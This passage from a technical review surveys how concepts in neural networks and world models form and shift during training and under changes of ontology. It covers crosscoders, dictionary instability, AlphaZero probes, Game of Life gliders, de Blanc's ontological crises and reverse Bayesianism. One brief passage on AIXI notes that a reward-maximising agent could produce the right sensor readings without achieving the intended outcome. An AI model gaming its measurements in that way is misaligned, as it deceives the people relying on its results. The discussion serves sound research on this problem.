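For example, effects of 0.01, 0.34 and 0.15 add up to 0.50, and dividing each by that total gives the vector [0.02, 0.68, 0.30]. Pythia has a feature with exactly this vector, which detects plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". The feature had little effect at 1 billion tokens, its largest effect at 4 billion, and a smaller effect at 286 billion.

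| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

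The early features mostly detect particular tokens, and the later ones detect grammatical groups. Accuracy barely changed between 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, yet new features for grammatical groups kept appearing. The feature for "man" nearly stopped mattering and then mattered again, so someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints would have called it stable.

The formula for the vectors drops the size and sign of a feature's effects. The vectors show only shares, so a feature with tiny effects can have the same vector as one with large effects, although Bayazit and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the features with the strongest effects. Without the sign, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another looks like one that helps at both.

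In BLOOM, features for single languages gave way to features that work across several. After 6 billion tokens, one feature detected main verbs only in English. Another feature detected relative pronouns in several languages, including "que", "that" and "who", and lasted through all three later checkpoints. The top features for different languages overlapped more by the end of training, but Hindi and Arabic shared less with the others, and much of Hindi's overlap came from punctuation. This looks like concepts merging, but people wrote the feature descriptions by hand, and Bayazit and colleagues warn that early features are harder to interpret.

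### Information that the output does not yet show

Performance can also give the wrong date for a concept. A language model's last layer produces a hidden state h, and an unembedding matrix, or readout, turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The score for token v is h · w_v, where w_v is that token's row in the matrix. Both parts change during training, so the change in the score is

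Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v.

A model's answers may improve because its hidden state improves, its readout improves, or both. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly from the hidden state whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. Swapping in readouts from other intermediate checkpoints didn't help. Dating the concept by the model's answers would therefore have placed it too late.

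He and colleagues also fitted a crosscoder to the readout, using each token's row at 32 checkpoints as the data. This requires the saved weights but no text. In three Pythia models, the readout reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. By step 1,000, linear probes on the rows of Pythia-160M could identify all 35 broad word categories tested, such as animal nouns. OLMo-2-7B changed most between 1% and 3% of the way through its first training stage, but this peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

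They then trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. Each fourfold increase in the readout's learning rate halved the step at which the typical readout feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. With a faster readout, the gap between what probes could find and what the models expressed also closed sooner, yet the final prediction errors were nearly the same. When a concept shows up in a model's answers therefore depends partly on a training setting that makes little difference to the finished model. The experiment used only one run per setting, in models with 31 million parameters.

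### Did the network change, or the dictionary?

All these results except the probes depend on learned dictionaries, which are not very repeatable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if comparing encoders and comparing decoders both matched it to the same feature in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions). Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B.

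The network was the same in each comparison, so none of this variation reflects a change in its concepts. Even with nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

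A later paper, *Position* (2025), is more encouraging. It reports an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features for one suitable type of dictionary, and argues that researchers should measure consistency routinely. This figure does not contradict the 30%, which is a share above a cut-off rather than an average correlation.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another dictionary. Many features were stable, reappearing nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never reappeared. Removing a given number of stable features damaged the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

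The unstable features did not recur individually, but together they covered much the same region of the activity space in every dictionary. Two dictionaries can describe the same region with different features, just as north and east describe positions on a map as well as north-east and north-west do. An apparent split or redefinition of a concept between two checkpoints may therefore reflect only a different choice of features. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary, with almost no loss of accuracy, by pooling features from many runs and keeping those that recurred most often.

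Unstable features responded to surface details, such as word fragments, more often than stable features did. The token detectors that Bayazit and colleagues found early in training are partly of this kind, although choosing features by their effect should favour stable ones. It therefore seems safer to claim a general shift from tokens to grammar than to claim that one particular detector disappeared.

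A crosscoder removes the need to match features between checkpoints, but a second crosscoder with different starting weights could still split the same activity into different features. Bayazit and colleagues tried three random starts and got consistently good reconstructions. This does not establish that the three crosscoders had the same features, since Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with the same objective on the same data can learn different ones.

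Crosscoders can also make a feature look new when it isn't. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the language model Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. Using a standard crosscoder, they found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. For each one, they calculated how much of the feature best fit the original model's activity and divided this by the amount that best fit the chat model's activity. A ratio near zero means the feature is new, while a ratio near one means it was equally present before chat training.

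Many of the features that seemed new were already present in the original model. In some cases, the penalty had shrunk a weak feature's decoder direction for the original model to zero. In others, the crosscoder had used different features to represent the original model's version of the concept. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest activations, with no direct penalty on decoder norms, largely avoided both problems.

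Bayazit and colleagues used the standard penalty, so a weak early version of a concept could look absent in their results. The Relative Indirect Effect would not reveal the mistake, because a feature whose direction has shrunk to zero has no effect to measure. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong activations, which should reduce the shrinking. It doesn't rule out the second problem, and they found a few very active features that had split across several entries.

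The choice of checkpoints also affects the results. In the main readout crosscoder for Pythia-1B, He and colleagues classified 24% of features as peaking early and then decaying. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. Similar caution applies to the features Ge and colleagues describe in networks before training, because dictionaries fitted to completely random networks can also yield features with plausible descriptions.

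The timing of the early reorganisation has better support, since different methods give similar results. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) fitted separate dictionaries to seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features by the tokens that activate them. The rate at which new features appeared fell about fortyfold in the first 1% of training. Some of this drop could be an artefact, because later gaps between checkpoints were 9 to 40 times longer than the first. If the same number of features were wrongly counted as new in each gap, the rate per step would still fall.

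Their finding that some features last is harder to explain away, because random differences between dictionaries would tend to break matches. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training, and most of these were already present at step 1,000. In the larger model, removing all of these persistent features raised prediction error by 0.52 nats (a logarithmic unit), compared with 0.14 for a similar number of equally broad but less persistent features. The tokens that activated the persistent features settled early, but the features' directions kept changing for much longer, which is consistent with the turning directions that Ge and colleagues saw.

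He and colleagues also measured how much the readout itself moved, without using a dictionary, and again found the largest changes early, by step 512. So the network itself clearly changes a lot at the start of training. But most of these dates come from the Pythia models, which share a training schedule, so step 1,000 may not hold for other models. The appearance or disappearance of any single feature is also much less certain than the overall timing.

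### Game-playing networks and other world models

Most of this evidence comes from language models, which are world models only in a loose sense, because the experiments concern grammar, not the effects of actions. The best long record from another field is an older chess study. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined a network that learned by playing against itself, without human games. They defined each human concept as a function that assigns a number to any position, such as a score for king safety. They then trained a sparse linear probe for every concept at every layer and many checkpoints, using positions from human games.

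Many concepts became easier to detect in the network starting at about training step 32,000 of a million, and its choice of moves changed rapidly in the same period. A second training run gave very similar results. Early on, the number and type of pieces best explained how the network valued a position. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important only later. McGrath and colleagues also trained control probes on the raw board and on random targets, and showed that for many concepts the network had computed something beyond its input.

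Some concepts also faded in the later layers of well-trained networks. Probes for threats and material imbalances worked best at an early layer and much worse at later ones. The network may use these concepts as intermediate steps and then discard them, or it may encode them in a form that a linear probe can't read. McGrath and colleagues trained a new probe at each checkpoint, so their results show when information about a concept was available, but not how long an old probe would have kept working.

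A network can also contain information before it can use that information. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studied AlphaZero on Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides, and compared probes with tests of whether the program could use a concept to win. AlphaZero had partial information about the bridge, a pair of stones that one enemy move cannot disconnect, before it learned to use the concept about 60% of the way through training. This resembles the delay in language models between information appearing in hidden states and appearing in answers.

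In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent's internal representations affect its plans. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and has no explicit world model. For each square, probes could read the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Changing these representations steered the agent towards different plans. The plans emerged during training together with the ability to benefit from extra computing time before a move, which links a change in the agent's concepts to a change in what it could do.

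Work on other world models mostly examines the finished network. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) used sparse dictionaries on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, and found features for a tile's colour and for whether it was likely to stay that colour. The study compares layers, not training checkpoints. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a joint-embedding predictor that learns from raw video frames, encodes physical quantities that probes can read. It would be a good candidate for a study across checkpoints, because probing the finished model cannot show when those quantities appeared or whether their encoding changed during training.

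Crosscoders can also be used outside language models. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses one to follow how features change as a network learns a series of tasks, a setting closer to a robot that keeps learning after deployment. For Dreamer-type and similar models, part of the obstacle is practical. Challagundla and colleagues point out that most interpretability software is built for language models and cannot represent actions or imagined futures, so researchers rewrite their tools for each architecture. Their software has adapters for several model families, but they have demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, which does not use actions.

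## Recognising the same concept when its parts change

Crosscoders and probes track a concept while learning changes the model. A concept's connection to the data can also change while the model stays the same, because the things the concept refers to can change or move. A dog remains the same dog as it replaces its cells, and a block remains the same block after the robot arm carries it across the camera image. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) calls this the problem of shifting structures. The post is part of a research agenda on LessWrong for building world models that people can read.

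### A glider in the Game of Life

Ruthenis's main example comes from John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. Each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it will be off. Under this rule, a pattern of five cells known as a glider travels diagonally:

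```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

After four steps the glider has its original shape again, one cell further down and one to the right. The cells never move. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett points out that motion appears only when we describe the grid in terms of gliders instead of cells. In that description, it is "one and the same glider" throughout.

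Suppose a world model defines "glider" by the five cells that are on at step 0, with the other four cells of their three-by-three square off. The definition is true at step 0 and false at every later step. By step 4, only one of the original five cells is on, and it forms the top of the glider instead of part of its middle row. A looser definition, "any five cells on in this four-by-four area", covers the glider at every step from 0 to 4. But it covers 4,368 arrangements, only 64 of which are gliders, and it fails once the glider leaves the area.

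The model could instead list every position and form a glider can take. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, a three-by-three square fits in 9,604 places, and a glider can take 16 forms (four shapes for each of four directions), which makes 153,664 patterns. Ruthenis tried defining such objects as functions of the whole grid and found that this very quickly became unwieldy. The list also wouldn't work on a larger grid. If the grid contained two gliders, the list wouldn't show which was which from one moment to the next.

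The concept is still useful. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every cell. Listing the 100-by-100 grid takes 10,000 bits, and naming the five cells that are on takes about 60. Giving the glider's place and form takes about 17, once the model has a definition of a glider. The concept also lets the model predict that after 200 steps the glider will be 50 cells further down and 50 to the right, without the two million updates needed to apply the rule to every cell. This works only if the glider doesn't run into anything, a condition Dennett also attaches to such predictions.

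### Changing parts and changing roles

The glider is one concept that attaches to different low-level variables over time. Ruthenis gives many other examples, including a program that adds two bits, which engineers can build from logic gates or write in Lisp, and an event that someone might see in person, watch on video or read about in a newspaper.

Conversely, the same low-level variable, such as a pixel or a word position, can provide information about different concepts at different times. A pixel in a camera image may show part of a dog now and part of a wall after the camera turns. The first word on a newspaper's front page may concern an election one day and a flood the next.

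*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (Ruthenis, 2025) describes how a system might learn a hierarchy of concepts from a fixed set of variables. The scheme allows for concepts that no single variable reveals. If eight adjacent cells are on somewhere in a large grid, for example, their shape is a property of the whole grid, and one cell reveals almost nothing about it. One variable can also serve two concepts at once, just as one person can belong to both a company and a political movement. But the scheme works only if each variable keeps the same relation to each concept in every sample, and for gliders and newspapers that relation changes between samples.

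Symbolic models avoid part of the problem because a predicate like clear(x) applies to any block, wherever it is. But something else has to find the blocks first, which is the difficult part in a learned model.

### Searching for a familiar concept

Ruthenis proposes that a system should keep transforming its data until the result matches a concept it has already learned. Translation-invariant networks do this for shifts in position, by applying the same pattern detectors across an image. Ruthenis wants a much broader set of transformations that also covers changes of viewpoint, medium and physical makeup.

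No method can recognise a concept under every possible transformation, because for any data and any concept, some function turns one into the other. For example, an empty grid would count as containing a glider if the transformation could switch on the right five cells. Ruthenis therefore assumes that the world is fairly simple and that some concepts tend to occur together. If you see a dog, the same dog will probably be there a moment later, and its owner is probably nearby. If you see a spiral galaxy, you can expect stars and planets. The system uses these expectations to decide which transformations to try first, and it stops when the transformed data match a pattern that is simple to state using the concepts it already has.

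Suppose a system has stored the glider's shape at step 0 and is then given the grid at step 4. Because a glider was just in the corner, the system searches nearby first, trying the eight possible shifts by one cell, and one of them fits. Specifying that shift takes only three bits, whereas specifying which cells to switch on in an empty grid takes about 60, so a test based on description length would accept the shift and reject the list of cells. Step 1 is harder because the shape itself has changed, and no shift, rotation or reflection of the stored shape will match it. The system could still succeed if its transformations included "run the grid forward three steps".

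Ruthenis compares this process to rereading an ambiguous sentence until one interpretation makes sense, or staring at a confusing painting until a face appears. The proposal is a sketch rather than an algorithm. It starts with an imagined computer that has unlimited power and has already worked out how likely all possible concepts are to occur together. Ruthenis doesn't explain how a real system would estimate those probabilities or generate the transformations, and ends the post by asking readers for ways to formalise the idea. In a later update on Manifund, a site for funding projects, Ruthenis gave a 50% chance of having the necessary theory within 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2028.

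### Which comes first, the concept or its examples?

The search can only find concepts the system already has. To learn a new one, the system needs many examples in which the concept's parts line up, but lining them up seems to require the concept. Ruthenis (2025), in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, recognises this circularity and calls the task of collecting suitable examples "dataset-assembly".

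The glider shows why it is hard to recognise the same concept when its parts change. If a learner watches only the three-by-three square where the glider starts, the number of cells that are on at each step is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1 and then 0 from there on. It sees one complete glider, followed by fragments. If its window moved one cell diagonally every four steps, it would see a complete glider at least once every four steps. But choosing that movement would require already knowing about gliders.

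Ruthenis gives an example from physics in which people solved the problem by choosing better variables. Someone studying a fluid can measure it at fixed points in space, where different material constantly flows past, or follow a single particle. A learner would have to discover such changes of viewpoint for itself by deciding which variables to consider, which samples of them to use, and which functions of them to compute. Ruthenis thinks a system must learn to do this jointly with learning and recognising concepts, but offers no method and describes the post as "little more than a stub".

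Earlier work on cellular automata, the family of grid worlds that includes Life, offers a way around part of the problem. Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues (2005), in *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems*, found moving structures without telling their program what to look for. For each point, the program records the recent states of all the cells that could have influenced it. It then groups together the pasts that lead to the same distribution of futures. Each group is a causal state s, and a point in that state gets the score

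C = −log₂ Pr(s).

A state that covers half of all points therefore scores 1 bit, and one that covers a thousandth scores about 10 bits. The regular background consists of common states with low scores, so moving particles stand out. The same procedure worked on two one-dimensional automata with quite different backgrounds and particles. In one, it picked out slips in the background's repeating pattern, which are hard to see by eye. It also worked on a two-dimensional automaton that forms spiral waves.

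The program can learn without first finding an object because it pools examples from every point. Pooling makes sense when the same rule applies everywhere, as it does in a cellular automaton. It wouldn't help with the newspaper, where a word's position has little to do with its subject.

The result is also a map of unusual points rather than a list of objects. *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures* (2018) goes further by selecting the causal states that stay localised in space and persist over time. On the automaton it examined, these structures closely matched those found by an older method.

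Even an automatic method depends on a choice of what to measure. Shalizi and colleagues tested a second filter, which alters small patches of cells and measures how much the future changes. On the spiral waves, this filter ranked the centres of the spirals highest and the boundaries between spirals lowest. The first filter ranked the boundaries highest, because predicting what happens there takes the most information. Learners using different filters would start with different candidate concepts.

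### Two alternatives to the search

In a reply to Ruthenis's post, one commenter suggests adding variables that control how other variables are connected. Let X be a set of variables, Y the context, and G a diagram with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others. The error from using G in context y is

D_KL( P(X | Y = y) ‖ ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | X_pa(i), Y = y) ).

Here pa(i) stands for the variables with arrows into Xᵢ. The product is the distribution that keeps only the dependencies in the diagram, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far it is from the true distribution. An error of zero means that the diagram omits no dependency that is present in that context.

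When a television shows a stadium, a pixel on the screen might exactly copy a stadium light that is on half the time. A diagram with no arrow between the light and the pixel then has an error of 1 bit. On another channel the error is 0, so the same diagram is correct. With interference the error falls in between, at about 0.53 bits if the pixel matches the light 90% of the time and about 0.19 bits if it matches 75% of the time. The commenter likes this continuity because a system could detect one diagram gradually getting worse while another improves.

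A glider's position could be such a context variable, since it determines which cells to read to find the glider's shape. The commenter adds that further variables could control the connections among the context variables, and so on indefinitely. Ruthenis had already tried "switch-variables" that select which part of the world the data describe, and found them clunky too. The error formula can compare diagrams, but someone still has to supply the diagrams and the context variable.

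Another commenter questions whether recognition needs an explicit search. Instead of searching for a dog by sliding and resizing a template over an image, a program could detect the most noticeable parts, join them into lines, and check whether the proportions match a dog's. On this view, people search through interpretations only when the normal process fails.

The same commenter applies the idea to a single glider in an otherwise empty world. Selecting every cell that changes over 1,000 steps reveals the glider's trail, and further analysis could narrow this down to the glider. This partly breaks the circularity, because "cells that change" is a useful category even for someone who has never heard of gliders. In a crowded world, though, many other patterns also change, and the commenter doesn't specify how to separate them.

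### Familiar words in new roles

The same word can stand for different things in different prompts, so language models constantly have to handle inputs whose roles change. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, measured how a model's internal activity responds to such changes. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a long sequence of words by moving at random between neighbours on the grid, and gave it to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They did not give the model the grid itself or change its weights.

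For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the activity in one layer over the last 50 tokens of the sequence. They then plotted these averages along the two directions in which they varied most. Once the sequence was long enough, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. In a similar test with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides by layer 26, matching their positions in the ring.

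To measure the change, they used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activity for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours on the grid and 0 for other pairs. The energy falls as neighbouring words become more alike. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting valid next words. When Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, repeated the experiment with sequences of 1,400 tokens, the model gave valid next words about 90% of the probability after roughly 1,000 tokens. Park and colleagues found that larger grids needed longer sequences before accuracy began to climb steeply.

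The model sometimes kept old meanings alongside new ones. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order, the two main directions in the model's representations still showed the days in calendar order, while the third and fourth showed the new ring. Even so, the model predicted the shuffled order well when it had enough context.

Park and colleagues conclude that the model reorganises its concepts to fit the prompt. Arditi offers a simpler explanation, based on the induction mechanism that language models acquire during training. Some attention heads (components that move information between positions) copy information from the previous word, and others look up what followed the current word the last time it appeared. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be one of its neighbours, so the model can always give a valid answer by repeating that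 word, without needing a map.

Switching off the 32 heads most involved in the lookup reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid pattern intact. Switching off the 32 main previous-word heads reduced accuracy to about 0.30 and also disrupted the pattern. Switching off 32 random heads had little effect. Arditi then took 16 random vectors and added to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors. This single step produced a grid.

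The grid may therefore be a by-product of mixing each word with the one before it. Park and colleagues do have some evidence that the grid affects predictions. When they changed one word's activity to match another's along the two main directions, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the second word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. But the change might only have made the lookup treat the first word as the second. Arditi acknowledges that mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear, and tested only one kind of task. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that the geometry depends on the kind of task in the prompt, which is another reason not to generalise from random walks.

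A more demanding test is whether a model can use the new arrangement for something else. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found similar geometry in four open models, three from Gemma 3 and one from OLMo 2. The models could continue a walk directly. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, even though the geometry was about equally clear in both cases.

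Lepori and colleagues also followed each walk with examples of a rule, such as "answer with the word two places down", and asked the models to apply it to a new word. Accuracy reached about 40% on the four-by-four grid and was poor in most other settings. Some models exceeded 75% on that grid when the prompt gave every word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The grid pattern was also weaker in the models' activity for words in the examples than for the same words in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", because a probe can find them but the model can't use them for a new task.

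They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of them did better than the open models when the words formed a line. Their accuracy fell sharply on grids, although the Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt described the layout.

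## Carrying beliefs and goals from an old vocabulary to a new one

Recognising a familiar concept in new data doesn't help if the revised world model no longer contains that concept. A goal that depends on the concept, like the diamond goal defined in terms of carbon atoms, may no longer specify any state to aim for. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

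An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal is defined by sensor readings, which stay available when its model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising the values that arrive through a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this approach because an agent could obtain the right readings without achieving the intended outcome, much as a strawberry-fetching robot could produce the right camera image without fetching a strawberry.

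### Mapping the new model onto the old one

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A second table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old and new models use the same actions and sensor readings. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one.

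A map φ connects the two models. For each new state s, it gives the probability φ(o | s) that s corresponds to the old state o. If U(o) is the utility of an old state (a number for how desirable it is), the new state's utility is the average

U′(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) U(o).

A second map, ψ, goes from old states to new ones. With good maps, each model can simulate the other. The agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The method therefore chooses φ and ψ to minimise

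Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences for all the starting states. (The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the table sizes incompatible. This version follows its verbal description.)

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A search from random starting maps found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle cell about equally between the two inner cells of the old model. The translated goal was to stand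 at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

A goal in the middle of the corridor is harder to translate. With four cells, "third from the left" and "second from the right" are the same cell, but with five they are different. If the agent had wanted to stand in that cell, de Blanc's best map would give a utility of about 0.5 to the third cell from the left and 1 to the second from the right, though nothing in the original goal justifies that preference.

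### When one old state becomes two

In one example, a robot has to put a strawberry in a bowl. Its old model has two states, "strawberry" with utility 1 and "empty" with utility 0. A scale under the bowl reads heavy, light or zero. The old model treats a strawberry's reading as random, with heavy and light equally likely each time. The robot then notices that the reading never changes while it waits, so it adopts a new model in which real strawberries are always heavy and wax ones are always light.

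Suppose waiting is the only action, and it leaves every state unchanged. The best φ sends both real and wax strawberries to the old strawberry state, and the best ψ sends that state back to real and wax with probability ½ each. A real strawberry translated into the old model and back comes back as wax half the time, which adds 1 bit. The old model also gives a real strawberry's heavy reading a probability of only ½, which adds another bit. Wax strawberries add 2 bits in the same way, and the remaining terms are zero, so the total is 4 bits. Matching wax strawberries to the empty bowl would make the total infinite, because the old model gives a light reading zero probability when the bowl is empty.

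The real and wax strawberries therefore both get utility 1. That is a mistake if the owner wanted something to eat, but the method cannot detect it because it compares how states behave and what readings they produce, and neither shows why the owner valued the old state.

In other cases, several maps fit equally well. Suppose the agent in the corridor can see only whether it is at an end, and its only action is a step in a random direction. Reversing the corridor then leaves both models' tables unchanged, so every map has a mirror image with the same total. One map puts the goal at the right end, and its mirror image puts it at the left. De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the models, so the names "left" and "right" can't break the tie.

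A translated goal can also be too coarse. If a robot's goal is to get as far right as possible and it learns that each cell contains ten smaller positions, a map from positions to cells gives all ten the same utility. The robot then has no reason to move further right within a cell. Mapping probabilities that change gradually from one position to the next would help, but the formula doesn't require them.

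De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It also doesn't cover continuous models or an agent that gets new sensors, so the paper is best seen as a precise statement of the problem with a solution for very small cases.

### Beliefs when a new possibility appears

Probability theory has a similar gap. Under its standard rule, conditionalisation, an agent that learns E should set its probability for A to its old probability for A given E. This moves probability among possibilities the agent has already considered, but doesn't determine how much to give to one it has only just thought of.

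The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the ratios among the old possibilities should stay the same:

P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B),

where P₊ is the probability after the discovery. Suppose a robot thinks a missing block is in the box with probability 0.6 and on the floor with probability 0.4. It then realises that someone may have taken the block, and gives this a probability of 0.2. The other two share the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio, which gives 0.48 and 0.32. The rule is "reverse" because conditioning the new beliefs on the old possibilities recovers the old beliefs, since 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6.

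The rule doesn't determine the 0.2 assigned to the new possibility, a limitation Schipper (2025) emphasises in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*. If the robot gave the new possibility 0.5 instead, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 for the old ones would also satisfy the rule.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, accept the rule for some discoveries but reject it as a general requirement. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship between them, so the ratio between two old possibilities has changed. The paper also argues that learning of special relativity changed physicists' relative confidence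 in old claims about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion.

Their third example splits existing possibilities instead of adding a new one. A filmgoer thinks that tonight's foreign film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy, then realises that its language could be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner seems likely to choose a film with easy language, which the filmgoer associates with thrillers. Suppose the film has an 80% chance of being easy, and thrillers make up 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones. The probability of a thriller is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, whereas reverse Bayesianism would have kept it at 0.5.

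A defender of the rule could reply that "affair" means something different once a surprise party is among the alternatives, so the old proposition's probability never changed. Steele and Stefánsson answer that this is ad hoc and makes the rule much less interesting. A defender could also say that the filmgoer is only correcting careless reasoning, but the filmgoer couldn't have made the inference without the concept of language difficulty.

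The most promising reply divides the change into two steps. The agent first makes room for the new possibility while keeping the old ratios, then revises its beliefs in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the steps to prompt the second. An engineer could build an agent that works this way, but the ratio rule would apply only to a temporary state, and the second step would need its own rule.

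Other versions relax the rule. Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) adds a conditioning step, and its rule reduces to reverse Bayesianism when that step changes nothing. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery rule out some old possibilities. In Halpern and Piermont's *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), the agent can be unsure how to interpret the new propositions, so a discovery can increase or reduce its uncertainty.

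### Which ratios should stay the same?

Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* presents a harder problem for reverse Bayesianism, using two cases with the same formal structure. In the first, you are staying in a flat and hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is either the landlord or Bob, the only tenant you know of, with probability 0.5 each. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. It seems reasonable to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely, say at 0.4 each, with 0.2 for the other tenant. The probability that the singer is a tenant then rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

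In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Your probability for heads should stay at 0.5, while lion falls from 0.5 to, say, 0.3 and Stonehenge gets 0.2. If you kept heads and lion equally likely, tails would be more likely than heads, even though the coin is fair.

Before each discovery, "tenant" and "Bob" had the same probability, as did "tails" and "lion". A reasoner should preserve the ratio for the narrower concept, Bob, in the first case and for the broader one, tails, in the second. No rule based only on the old probabilities and the logical relations can give both answers. Mahtani concludes that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they haven't consciously considered, and that these attitudes determine which ratio to keep. That is plausible for tenants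 and coins, but Mahtani doesn't extend it to radically new concepts, which are the hardest cases for a learned world model.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that the agent must decide which propositions in the new vocabulary correspond to which old ones before applying a rule about ratios, and that a reformulated reverse Bayesianism can then deal with Mahtani's cases. This makes the rule workable by moving the difficult decision to the earlier step of choosing the correspondence. Roussos leaves open how to make that choice, apart from recommending that agents disturb their earlier reasoning as little as possible.

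De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends ordinary probability theory instead. On this view, the agent always has a catch-all proposition for whatever it hasn't thought of, so a discovery only splits an existing possibility. Schipper gives an example with coloured balls in an urn. An agent assigns ½ to red, ¼ to blue and ¼ to any new colour. When it discovers green, it divides the last ¼ between green and colours still unknown, and doesn't change the probabilities of red and blue.

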